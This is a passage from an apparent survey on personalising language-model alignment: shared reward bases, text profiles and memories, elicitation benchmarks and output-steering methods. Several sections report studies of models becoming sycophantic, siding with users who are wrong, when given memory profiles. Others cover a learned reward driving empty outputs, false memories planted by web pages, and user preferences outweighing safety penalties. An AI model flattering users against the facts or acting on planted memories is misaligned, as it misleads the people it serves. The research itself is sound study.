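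In the test, one answer was GPT-4o's default, limited to a short paragraph. To make the other, the team had GPT-4o revise it many times, each time with a random pair of traits, and picked the revision that scored highest under the volunteer's weights. The personalised answer won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%), counting "neither" as a tie. The paper's abstract mentions ten answers per user, but this study used 15.

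This is encouraging because the base rewards helped with real users despite coming entirely from simulated ones. But the design can't separate the benefit of personalising from the benefit of revising. Suppose most people prefer a slightly livelier answer than GPT-4o's default. PReF would learn that from almost every volunteer and win most comparisons without finding any difference between volunteers. The study didn't include a third answer chosen with another volunteer's weights, which would have settled this. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the seven attributes behind the base rewards may not include anything the indifferent volunteers care about.

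### LoRe's restriction on the weights

LoRe uses the same formula but a simpler training procedure, which leaves the embeddings fixed and learns only V and the weights. Bose and colleagues choose the number of base rewards, between 2 and 50, by testing on held-out data. Each user in the pool counts equally in training, regardless of how many choices they made.

Unlike PReF, LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. Each user's reward is then a weighted average of the base rewards, and the weights can be read as shares, such as 70% brevity and 30% formality. The restriction also partly replaces PReF's penalty, because if a new user makes the same kind of choice every time, the weights move to 100% on one base reward and can go no further.

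Requiring each user's weights to add up to one limits what LoRe can represent, most obviously when there is only one base reward. Every user's weight must then be 1, so everybody gets the same reward. If one person loves brevity and another hates it, signed weights can describe them as +1 and −1 on a single base reward, but LoRe needs a second base reward that favours length. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* demonstrates this with 60 simulated users who often disagree. With one base reward, LoRe predicted 50.9% of held-out choices, no better than guessing, while a model with signed weights predicted 89.0%. With two base rewards, LoRe predicted 88.8%.

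A developer can always address this by adding base rewards, so it makes the method less efficient rather than unworkable. A formatting error in LoRe's released code inflated its published accuracies, so they don't show how well it predicts real people's choices.

### Why a base reward has no fixed meaning

w_u doesn't necessarily describe the person. The user with eight choices has weights of 1.04 for brevity and 0.35 for formality, but may not care three times as much about brevity as about formality.

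Now suppose that training had produced two different base rewards, "brevity plus formality" and "brevity minus formality". The same user would have weights of 0.69 and 0.35 on these, because

0.69 × (brevity + formality) + 0.35 × (brevity − formality) = 1.04 × brevity + 0.35 × formality

Every response gets the same reward as before, and the same conversion works for every other user, so no amount of preference data can show which version is right. In general, for any invertible K × K matrix R, replacing V with VR and every w_u with R⁻¹w_u changes no prediction. The data can therefore determine each user's overall reward, V w_u, and the set of rewards that mixing can produce, but not the individual columns of V.

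*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* points out that a suitable R can make a base reward resemble a concept such as "helpfulness" as closely as one likes. A claim that the third base reward "is" humour therefore means little unless some further rule fixes the base rewards. PReF's penalty does not fix them, because rotating the base rewards leaves the overall size of each user's weights unchanged. Retraining V also changes what users' stored weights mean, so the provider has to refit them from the original choices or convert them.

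LoRe's restriction rules out most choices of R, because they would make some user's weights negative. With three base rewards, users lie inside a triangle whose corners are the base rewards, but a slightly larger triangle may contain them equally well. *Population-Level Generative Modeling for Ranking Data* (2026) gives conditions under which the corners are unique in a related model, where people rank whole lists of items. For each type of preference, the data must include at least one person who holds only that type, and no type can be a blend of the others. It is hard to check whether a real pool of users contains such people.

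### What the training population must contain

Suppose each person in the pool cares equally about brevity and formality, though some care more about both than others do. Their choices depend only on the sum of the two scores, so training can learn "brevity plus formality" but cannot separate them. The model then cannot describe a new user who likes brevity and dislikes formality, however many choices that person makes.

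Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, ruled this out by assuming that the users' weight vectors span the K-dimensional space. With eight base rewards, for example, there must be eight users whose weight vectors are linearly independent. Under this assumption, they showed that pooling everyone's data makes learning more efficient.

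In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asked how much of this diversity is necessary. In his model, users arrive one at a time with prompts and choose between sampled answers. After each choice, the system refits the base rewards and every user's weights. Its regret is the total reward users lose over time when its top-ranked answer isn't the one they would like best.

The main theorem bounds total regret by a fixed limit, however long the system runs, if the users' weights span every reward direction that could change somebody's best answer. If they do not, in the worst case regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so mistakes become rarer but never stop. This holds for any learning method that keeps sampling answers in roughly the same proportions as the starting model. Full diversity in Park and colleagues' sense is therefore enough but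 not always necessary, because the system does not need to learn a direction that never affects which answer is best. For a fixed data set, under the same condition, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Each user's reward must be a mix of base rewards the model can learn, and choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two options. Each user's best answer must also beat the runner-up by at least a fixed margin on essentially every prompt. This is hard to satisfy with text, since changing one word in the best answer usually gives another that is almost as good. Kang defends the assumption by arguing that people judge close pairs unreliably anyway, so it is reasonable to treat imperceptible differences as no difference.

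His simulations tested only the favourable case, in which the users are diverse. Ten users with ten base rewards made 400,000 choices, or about 40,000 each, and regret almost stopped growing after an early learning phase.

The theorem also covers a fixed set of users and not newcomers. For newcomers, Barreto and colleagues provide a bound on how far a model's error on its training raters can differ from its error on the whole population. With m raters who make n choices each, its main term is

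√( (2g / m) × (W / n + B) )

W measures how much the model's error varies across one rater's choices, B measures how much its average error varies across raters, and g depends only on how confident one wants to be. Collecting more choices from the same raters shrinks W / n, but only adding raters can reduce the contribution from B.

If W and B are equal and the budget is 10,000 comparisons, this term is about seven times smaller with one comparison from each of 10,000 raters than with 100 from each of 100 raters. In simulations by Barreto and colleagues, accuracy on new users also improved with the number of raters. But one comparison is not enough to estimate a rater's K weights, and PReF's starting table needs different people to judge the same pairs. A developer who took only one comparison from each rater to tighten the bound would therefore have trouble learning the base rewards at all.

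## Writing inferred preferences down as text profiles and memories

The weights and vectors described so far only have meaning within the reward model they belong to. The alternative is a text profile, which a language model writes after reading the user record. It might say that the user "prefers short answers to factual questions but full detail in recipes". The system adds this text to the prompt when the user next asks for something. This requires no new reward model and works even with a commercial model whose internals nobody outside the company can change, but it relies far more on the judgement of the language model that writes the profile.

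### From the user record to the prompt

The system first has to extract evidence of preferences from the record, and most events provide very little. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from more than a million social-media events, of which nearly 64% were skips. Someone who scrolls past a post may dislike it or may just be in a hurry, so the team ignored single skips and looked for repetition. Explicit actions, such as likes, earned a preference one point each, and implicit ones, such as lingering over a post, earned half a point. A long-term preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit. Thresholds like these keep a stray click from being recorded as a preference, but they would also discard a strong preference that comes up only twice a year.

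The model then summarises the evidence and can easily lose the conditions on a preference. The profile above might shrink to "prefers short answers", which is wrong for recipes. The summary also tends to omit how strong the evidence was, since a summariser could write the same sentence whether the user chose a concise answer once or did so consistently over a long record. But leaving things out can also help. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that rewrites a general profile for a particular task. The rewritten profiles kept only 22.8% of the text, yet performance rose by an average of 3.82 points over 39 combinations of task and model.

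A system that keeps every entry stores outdated preferences alongside current ones. Repeatedly rewriting a single profile instead can lose information with each rewrite. Jiang and colleagues found that memory systems that repeatedly compressed long histories lost material from the middle.

A long list of memories can't usefully be included in every prompt, so many systems retrieve only the entries most similar to the current request. This can miss relevant entries about other topics. For example, when a user asks for a birthday cake recipe, the system may not retrieve a nut allergy they mentioned while discussing airline snacks.

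Finally, the model can use too little or too much of what it retrieves. *PairPref* (2026) therefore treats following a preference and holding it back where it doesn't apply as separate skills. A model that overuses what it retrieves may constantly bring up the same interest, reveal something sensitive, or flatter the user. Jiang and colleagues found that adding a memory system increased such over-personalisation in some models and reduced it in others.

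### Learning from a user's edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) developed an early version of this whole loop for writing assistants in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. They call the general framework PRELUDE and their method CIPHER.

When the user supplies a document, CIPHER retrieves the preference descriptions stored with the most similar earlier documents (one or five of them). A language model merges these descriptions into one and writes a draft that follows it. After the user edits the draft, the model proposes a preference that would explain the edits, and CIPHER stores it. If the user changes almost nothing, CIPHER stores the description it has just used, because a model asked to explain missing edits would wrongly conclude that the user has no preferences. However, if a user leaves a poor draft alone out of haste, CIPHER stores a wrong description.

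Gao and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 playing the user, over 200 documents per run. The simulated user wanted something different for each type of document, for example bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a children's story for news articles, and CIPHER had to work without being told the type. The cost was the total number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user inserted, deleted or replaced:

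| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description based on all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits placed in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by just under a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Using a single description for all documents produced worse summaries than no learning, so each preference had to be tied to a context. Even so, CIPHER's summaries needed five times as much editing as those written from the true preference.

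The simulated user wanted abstracts of scientific papers turned into tweets with emojis. The stored descriptions that Gao and colleagues sampled from rounds 20, 111 and 193 all include the emojis, but they also include bullet points, which the user wanted only for Wikipedia pages. Retrieval may have mixed up the two kinds of factual text, and the user's edits never made the mistake clear enough for the system to remove it.

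Seven human evaluators preferred CIPHER's summaries to those based on past edits in 11 of 15 comparisons. Three people also edited summaries, but they followed preferences that the researchers had given them, so this experiment did not test whether CIPHER can infer a person's own preferences.

### Checking a persona against held-out choices

Preference pairs don't record why a user preferred one response, and a model asked for a reason can nearly always invent a plausible one. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the model's explanations on preference pairs set aside from each user's data. There are typically 5 to 15 pairs per user in total.

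1. A language model sees a pair without knowing anything about the user, guesses which response the user chose, and explains its guess. SynthesizeMe discards the explanation if the guess was wrong. It repeats this ten times with different selections of pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the held-out choices.
2. The model turns the surviving explanations into a persona, a short description of the user.
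3. With the persona in the prompt, SynthesizeMe repeats the first step to find which of the user's past choices are most useful to quote as examples. The final prompt contains the persona and these examples.

The check is sensible but weak with so little data. If there are four held-out choices, a worthless set of explanations will still predict all four correctly one time in 16. If the ten attempts are independent, at least one of them will do so 48% of the time.

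Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe on the choices of 854 people from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two unnamed chatbots. Their main baseline imitated ChatGPT's memory by keeping a running list of insights about the user. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, SynthesizeMe beat this baseline by 4.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, but the quoted examples without the persona did equally well there.

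They also checked whether the personas described the right people. PRISM's participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched its user's statement. With the largest Llama, 56.1% of personas matched. When they paired personas with random users, between 46% and 47% matched. The personas therefore contained some information about the individual, but much of what they described would have fit other users too.

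### Training the summariser and the generator

CIPHER and SynthesizeMe both rely on a language model's existing ability to describe people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, train that ability directly. One language model, the summariser, reads the user's record and writes a summary, and a second, the generator, answers prompts with the summary in view. All users share both models. The training objective for both is the DPO loss with the summary added:

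−log σ( β log [π(chosen | prompt, summary) / π_ref(chosen | prompt)] − β log [π(rejected | prompt, summary) / π_ref(rejected | prompt)] )

Here π is the generator and π_ref is the starting model, which is not given the summary. If a summary makes the chosen answer ten times as probable and the rejected one half as probable, then with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.555, compared with 0.693 for a summary that has no effect. A summary that only repeats what is obvious from the prompt does not lower the loss.

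Chen and colleagues train the summariser with reinforcement learning because the loss cannot be differentiated through sampled text. The summariser writes eight summaries for each user, and training makes the ones with the lowest loss more likely. The generator stays fixed during this stage. In an optional second stage, they train the generator on the finished summaries with the same loss.

The main tests used three data sets: ELIX, with scientific explanations for five levels of education; Review, with media reviews that differ in sentiment and length; and Roleplay, with conversations for detailed synthetic characters. The record contained four preference pairs per user, or eight for Roleplay. GPT-4o, which could see the user's true persona, judged how often each method beat an unpersonalised 3-billion-parameter Llama:

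| What the generator received | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's raw choices | 49% | 53% | 35% |
| Summary from an untrained summariser | 47% | 58% | 39% |
| POPI's summary | 64% | 81% | 55% |
| POPI's summary, generator also trained | 64% | 88% | 70% |
| LoRe's user vector, generator also trained | 51% | 68% | 65% |

On ELIX, POPI's summaries averaged 53 tokens, compared with 3,175 for the raw choices. A short summary from the untrained model won only 48% of the time, so brevity alone does not explain the gain. Training also changed the content. For a user with a child's level of knowledge, the trained summary mentioned "child-centric language and simple definitions", while the untrained summaries were long and much alike.

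Because the summaries are ordinary text, Chen and colleagues could also give them to eight other models that had not been used in the training. The average win rate was 71% on ELIX and 80% on Review, but 53% on Roleplay, where Claude 4 Sonnet did worse with the summary (38%) than without one. Eight choices on scattered topics revealed little about the detailed characters in Roleplay.

Text summaries do not always transfer to other models. When the team trained a smaller summariser and generator in alternation, so that each could adapt to the other, the summaries grew from 223 tokens to 2,048. An untrained generator given these summaries won only 17% of comparisons, apparently because they had become specialised for the generator trained with the summariser.

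### A fixed vocabulary of preferences

*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines 90 dimensions of preference, whereas POPI's summariser may write anything. The dimensions come from psychological theories of personality and needs, alignment research, and the interest tags of social platforms. A user's preference on each dimension is positive, negative or neutral. The paper's data set, AlignX, contains over 1.3 million examples, about 93% of them from Reddit.

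To build an example, a language model rated the replies to a post on every dimension, and the team picked two contrasting replies as a preference pair. The Reddit data were anonymous, so the team couldn't look up what else the same person had written. Instead, they searched for 16 other comments, or 16 other pairs, that reflected the same preferences as the chosen reply. An AlignX "user" therefore combines text from different people who seem alike.

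Li and colleagues trained two versions of a model on these data. One reads the record directly, while the other first converts it into directions on the 90 dimensions and puts the non-neutral directions into words. Li and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 17.06% over existing methods across four benchmarks.

Accuracy on AlignX itself depended heavily on the type of record. After training on all the data, the version that reads the record directly was 91% accurate when given a written description of the user, but only 58% to 60% accurate when given comments or choices. The descriptions made the task easy because a language model had written each one by comparing the two replies in the pair to be predicted. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to how well the model infers preferences from behaviour. The other version scored 71% on full records and 91% when given the correct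 directions, so Li and colleagues conclude that inferring the preference is harder than acting on it. POPI's accuracy on AlignX was also low, at 50% to 51%, when it summarised comments or choices and the generator had no further training.

### Discovering preferences through conversation

A system that has recorded little about a user can ask the user about their preferences. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models do this, using three language models in separate roles. The User has hidden preferences and answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing. The Assistant, the model under test, asks one question per turn and then attempts the task. The Judge checks whether the attempt satisfies every hidden preference, and the conversation ends as soon as an attempt satisfies them all.

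The first task is the game of 20 Questions, in which the Assistant has to identify an object. In the others it answers a request for advice or summarises a text, with up to ten turns. These are the success rates, averaged over topics:

| Assistant | 20 Questions, category known | 20 Questions, category unknown | Advice, three preferences | Summary, three preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | 39% | 73% | 76% |
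| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 42% | 63% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 47% | 52% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 32% | 61% | 52% |

Success often depended more on the topic than on the model. With three hidden preferences, the models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but between 17% and 50% of the time on shopping. In one restaurant conversation, Qwen asked about regional dishes and festivals for four turns before discovering that the user avoided spicy food. In the most frequent errors, though, the Assistant learned a preference and then neglected it later in the conversation or followed it only partly.

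In a variant of the summary task, the User could comment on drafts without waiting for a question. GPT-4o-mini then succeeded at least 98% of the time, compared with 64% to 80% when the User had to wait, so it could satisfy preferences once the User had stated them. All these figures are approximate, because GPT-4o followed its instructions as Judge in only 74% of the conversations checked.

### Long histories and changing preferences

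Those four models are now old, but much stronger ones still do poorly with long records. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on daily logs that 42 people had kept for 28 to 44 days. The participants also answered 100 four-option questions about their preferences. The best model predicted 55.0% of the answers from the logs alone, compared with 25% for guessing. The best score rose to 73.2% when the models also received a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of the survey answers. The logs contributed considerably more than the profile.

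Roughly half the events in these logs were synthetic. Zhang and colleagues added them to fill gaps and wrote some to hint at the person's survey answers. Removing the hints lowered accuracy in the best-informed setting by 3 to 6 points, so accuracy on purely real logs would probably be somewhat lower.

POPI and AlignX both treat a user's preferences as stable, which is doubtful over months or years. *WASP* (2026) compares how well different parts of a user's history help a model predict that user's next texts, in two data sets of reviews and abstracts. The most recent part helped most. The oldest part kept about half of the most recent part's advantage over a different user's history in one data set, and only 7% in the other.

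Benchmarks such as HorizonBench now focus on changing preferences, and the results depend heavily on the task. *PreCoMem* (2026) describes a memory system that answered questions about five constructed users over 1,050 turns of dialogue, during which each user's preferences changed three times unannounced. Its accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 82.0%. *UserToolBench* (2026) sets a harder task, carrying out exactly the right series of actions under the user's latest preference. In a small trial with ten profiles, GPT-5.4 succeeded 30% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 38% and GLM-5 49%.

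### Text compared with vectors

A major advantage of a text profile is that the user can correct it. Someone who finds "avoids spicy food" in their profile can delete it, whereas nobody can tell whether a weight of 0.35 on the third base reward is a mistake. Gao and colleagues count this among CIPHER's advantages, though they did not test whether users notice or fix errors. A correction also helps only if the model respects it. Models neglected preferences in the conversation benchmark, which gives some reason to doubt that they will.

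Text can also express a preference that nobody in the shared training pool had. A language model can act on a user's request for train puns the first time it reads it, whereas LoRe would need a base reward that covers such puns. Unlike a stored weight, a sentence also remains usable when the provider replaces the model.

A text profile, unlike a set of eight weights, can also hold information unrelated to taste, such as a diagnosis, an employer's name or an instruction to recommend a particular shop. Chen and colleagues warn that sending readable summaries to another company's model discloses the user's preferences to that company, and that nothing in their training objective keeps personal details out of the summaries. A false memory planted by a web page can look exactly like one the user supplied, unless the system also records where each memory came from.

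## Changing the model's output to fit the inferred preference

Once a system has inferred a reward r_u for user u, through an encoder or a set of weights, the language model still has to write differently for that person. The usual target is the objective of ordinary RLHF with the user's own reward in place of the shared one:

maximise: average of r_u(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the personalised model and π_ref the base model. The divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π, so collecting terms turns the objective into

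β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*), where π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r_u(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities in π\* add up to one, and it does not depend on π. The remaining divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the best personalised model under this objective. Multiplying probabilities by an exponential in this way is called exponential tilting.

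For example, a base model might write concise and detailed answers equally often, while one user picks concise answers 80% of the time and another picks detailed ones 80% of the time. Each user's choices correspond to a reward gap of ln 4 between the two styles. Tilting multiplies the odds of a concise answer by 4^(1/β) for the first user and divides them by the same number for the second.

| β | Concise answers, first user | Concise answers, second user |
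|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |

At β = 1 the model writes in each style as often as the user would choose it, and at lower values it uses the preferred style more often than that. The results also depend on the base model. If it wrote concisely only one time in ten, the first user would get 31% concise answers at β = 1. No finite reward can make the model produce an answer that has zero probability under the base model.

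Nobody can compute Z for real text, because it is a sum over every answer the model could write. All the methods below therefore approximate π\*, and they differ mainly in when they do the computation.

### Training the language model with the user latent as input

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced P-RLHF, which trains one language model for all users and includes the user latent in its input. Each user has a block of ten vectors, each the same size as the vectors that represent words, which the system places before the prompt. In one version, the block is a generic part plus the user's own offset. In another, it is a weighted mix of K shared blocks, much like the mix of base rewards in LoRe.

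A two-part DPO loss trains the blocks and the language model together. The first part trains the model to predict a user's choice from that user's block, and the second trains it to predict the same choice from the generic block. The second part prepares the model for new users, who get the generic block and whatever they have written about themselves.

In a test with six simulated users, GPT-4 preferred P-RLHF's answers to those of an ordinary DPO model 91% of the time. It also preferred them 70% of the time to those of a model that had the user's true preference in its prompt but no preference training. On PRISM, P-RLHF's best version won 66% of comparisons with a DPO model that received the same written profiles. That test had only 76 comparisons and counted a tie as a win for both sides. Half of its 20 users were absent from the training data, so any advantage on their prompts came from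 the part of the system shared across users.

### Adapters

A developer can instead train a separate adapter for each user. The usual kind, LoRA, adds small matrices to the model's existing weights. This takes less storage than keeping a full model for each user, but every training step still runs the whole language model.

*Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a latent adapter to fit a new preference without running the language model. In a one-off pretraining stage, an encoder compresses each of the model's own answers into 32 numbers, and the adapter turns those numbers into extra context from which the model learns to reproduce the answer. Changing the numbers then changes the model's output. To fit a new preference, the method draws random sets of numbers for each preference pair,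 favours those that the encoder associates more with the chosen response than with the rejected one, and trains a small network to produce such sets.

With Llama-3-8B on eight GPUs, fitting one preference took 0.63 hours, compared with 4.27 for LoRA. The method also needed 26 hours of pretraining, so its total time falls below LoRA's from about the eighth preference. The main model stayed frozen throughout this test, whereas pretraining updated it in the experiments with smaller models. Each "preference" was a type of reply, such as a question, with about 71,500 labelled pairs to learn from, which is unlike the preferences of a real user. The speed is convincing, but the experiment provides little evidence about users who make ten choices.

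### Guiding the choice of each word

Other methods leave the model alone and intervene while it writes. The exact rule for the next token follows from the tilting formula:

π\*(next token) ∝ π_ref(next token) × (average of e^(r_u/β) over the ways the base model might finish the answer)

Finding that average would require finishing the answer many times for every candidate token. *ARGS* (2024), an early method of this kind, instead adjusts each token's score by the reward of the text so far. But a reward model trained on complete answers can easily score half a sentence wrongly. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found that a reward model's accuracy at ranking finished responses poorly predicts how well it steers individual tokens.

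Guidance also slows every response. *PAD* (2024), a personalised form of guidance, took two to three times as long as ordinary generation and needed about 17 gigabytes of extra memory. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores fell when the guidance was too strong.

### Choosing the best of N answers

The simplest approach is to sample N answers from the base model and keep the one with the highest r_u. In the example above, the first user gets a detailed answer only if all N are detailed. With four samples, 94% of answers are concise, about the same as tilting with β = 0.5, and with 20 samples the result matches β = 0.1. But because this method uses only the order of the rewards, four samples would also give 94% concise answers to a user who barely prefers them, whereas tilting would hardly change that user's output.

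*PrefReward* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines this selection with a user profile that people can read. It defines 41 style labels, such as "formal", "vivid" and "humor". A language model reads a text the user wrote and, at each token, gives the relative probability that each label would be the next word. Averaging these probabilities over the text gives 41 shares, and ten past texts give a ten-row matrix. The system scores ten candidate answers in the same way and keeps the one whose shares are closest to the average row. It only chooses between finished answers, although the paper calls this guided decoding.

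The matrix needs no training, and a user could inspect it. Its labels may be misleading, since a review of a formal dress could raise the "formal" share without being formal. Averaging the rows also blends a user's different styles, such as being funny about films and serious about medicine. The gains were small. On product reviews, word overlap with what the user wrote rose from 0.314 to 0.316 with one model, and from 0.328 for the best alternative to 0.339 with another. Wu and colleagues did not compare their selector with a generic one choosing from the same ten answers.

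When a model writes several answers and a selector picks one, the selector seems to be the weak point. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) had a model write 64 answers per prompt and measured how much an ideal selector, one that could see the user's own text, would improve the result. The best of four generic reward models captured at most 23% of that gain, and under 12% on eight of nine data sets. A ranker with 2.8 million parameters, which uses the generator's internal state, did better than all four on every data set. It also adds almost no computation to a response, whereas scoring the answers with an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about as much computation as writing them. Using the ranker to steer uncertain tokens in a single answer usually worked about as well as choosing from two to four answers.

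The ideal selector's results probably overestimate the gain available from selection, since some of 64 answers will share words with the user's text by chance. The same answer scored best on a second measure of word overlap in only 12% to 37% of cases.

The costs compare as follows. The results come from different tasks and measures, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | Shared training | Work per user | Work per response | Reported result |
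|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | Whole model, once | Learned in the shared run | One answer | 66% wins over DPO with a written profile |
| LoRA adapter | 2 hours | 4.3 hours | One answer | Desired type of reply: 25% to 38% |
| Latent adapter | 26 hours | 0.6 hours | One answer | Desired type of reply: 25% to 40% |
| Token guidance (*PAD*) | A reward model | Inferring the preference | 2–3 times the usual time | Better reward scores, up to a point |
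| Matrix of style labels | None | Reading ten past texts | Ten answers | Word overlap up by 0.002 to 0.011 |
| Small ranker | One ranker per data set | None | Up to 64 answers | 45–94% of the gain from a fine-tuned 8B reward model |

A provider with millions of users can hardly spend hours on training for each one, so in practice it chooses between one large training run shared by all users and extra computation for every response.

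### When the inferred reward is wrong

Tilting exponentiates any error in r_u along with the reward. If the system overestimates one answer's advantage by δ, tilting multiplies that answer's odds by an extra factor of e^(δ/β).

In the two-type example, the system infers the wrong type for about 6% of users after five choices. These users still get their preferred style 20% of the time at β = 1, but almost never at β = 0.1. Across all users, however, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the share of well-matched answers from 76% to 94%. A developer who tracks only this average will therefore keep lowering β, even though this increases the harm to the misjudged users.

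Even with a more cautious reward, the model can still choose one style almost every time. After three concise choices and two detailed ones, the odds are only 4 to 1 that the user is the concise type, and averaging over both types shrinks the reward gap from 1.39 to 0.83. At β = 0.1, the model still favours concise answers at odds of 4,096 to 1, although one in five users with this history wants detailed answers.

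Errors of this kind are common. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised reward models, the best frontier model tested was less than 76% accurate in every subject area.

A reward can also fit every recorded choice and still fail on other outputs. Li and colleagues trained P-RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts with ten simulated users, three of whom always chose the shorter summary. For those three, the language model learned to write nothing. No training example was empty, but the Bradley–Terry model treats a user who always picks the shorter text as preferring shorter text without limit. Li and colleagues consider the empty output optimal, which is correct for the simulated users, but a real person who made the same choices would presumably still want a summary.

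### Agreeing with the user too much

People often like to hear that they are right, so a system that fits its answers to a user may learn to agree when it shouldn't, which is called sycophancy. Memories and text profiles can cause it just by being in the prompt, without any explicit reward.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 American students. They asked five models about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user was at fault. Without context, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 36% of Claude Sonnet 4's were sycophantic. Adding a memory profile of the student raised these rates by 45 and 33 percentage points, while adding the raw conversations raised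 them by 12 and 2. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence in LLMs*, by Kelley and Riedl (2026), reports more mixed results. They gave nine models randomly generated descriptions of a user's age, job and personality. On posts from the same Reddit forum, the answers became more validating and more hedged but assigned no less blame. On requests for advice, personal context made the models challenge users more, and the personalised answer was the more accepting of the user's framing in only 27% of comparisons. In debates, the models became more open to the user's view, and they gave up their position more often when the other side argued from personal experience. Sycophancy did not rise systematically on factual questions.

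The two studies may have found different results on the Reddit conflicts because their prompts differed. Jain and colleagues told the models to use the memory profile to personalise, whereas Kelley and Riedl gave no instruction about the description. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the profile's content.

The kind of information a system stores also matters, because a memory may record a user's mistaken belief, while a personality description contains no claim to agree with. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user defends a misconception and later asks a related question. Given the full conversation, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one on 5.7% of moral questions. Given memories extracted by Mem0, a commercial memory service, it did so on 41.2%. On science questions, the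 rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

The main cause was memory extraction, which tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. When the user had accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%. Replacing the extracted memories with short summaries of what the user and the assistant each said reduced the rate from 41.0% to 12.8% and slightly improved the model's recall of facts from long conversations.

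Simply warning the model against misusing memories works less well. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all seven lowered accuracy on factual questions, from 74% without memory to between 56% and 63%. An instruction to use memories only when appropriate helped some systems when a memory conflicted with evidence, but it lowered scores by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the model should have used the memory. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) instead adjusts the model's internal state as it answers, and reports substantially better factual accuracy with personalisation intact.

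### Safety limits as a constraint

If a developer handles safety by subtracting a penalty from the reward for harmful answers, a user's inferred preference can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 5 and the system has inferred that a user values a harmful answer 6 units above a safe one. The harmful answer then scores 1 unit higher, and at β = 0.1 tilting multiplies its odds by about 22,000. Even if the base model gave that answer once in a thousand times, the personalised model would give it more than 95% of the time. A larger penalty only raises the preference needed to outweigh it, since an inferred reward has no upper limit.

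A constraint removes the trade-off. The system first defines a set of permitted answers, without consulting r_u, and tilts only within that set:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r_u(x, y)/β) if y is permitted, and 0 otherwise

A forbidden answer then stays excluded however high its reward. This fits Gârbacea's proposal to personalise tone and length but keep safety the same for everyone. It also limits the damage from a false entry in the user record, because the entry can change the style of an answer but cannot lift the restriction. This is easy to build with best-of-N selection, where the system can discard forbidden answers before ranking the rest and refuse if no answers remain.

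In P-RLHF, the model adds an offset for each user to the generic part of that user's block. Li and colleagues describe the generic part as holding what people have in common, including their preferences about safety, but nothing in the training prevents an offset from cancelling it.

The constraint depends on the check that decides which answers are permitted, and this check will sometimes block harmless answers and let harmful ones through. The user's profile must not make the check more lenient, or a planted memory could cause it to permit harmful answers. Personal information can still justify a stricter limit, for instance on recipes for someone with a nut allergy. Sycophancy is harder to rule out this way, because telling someone they were right in a quarrel is acceptable when it is true.

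## Tests on real people's preference data

Every method described so far assumes that an inferred preference predicts a user's later choices better than the tastes people share. Researchers can't test this assumption on simulated users, because those users were designed to have distinct tastes. Testing it requires real people who have each made enough choices to train a model on some and check it on the rest. Researchers mostly use two public data sets for this.

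### PRISM and Community Alignment

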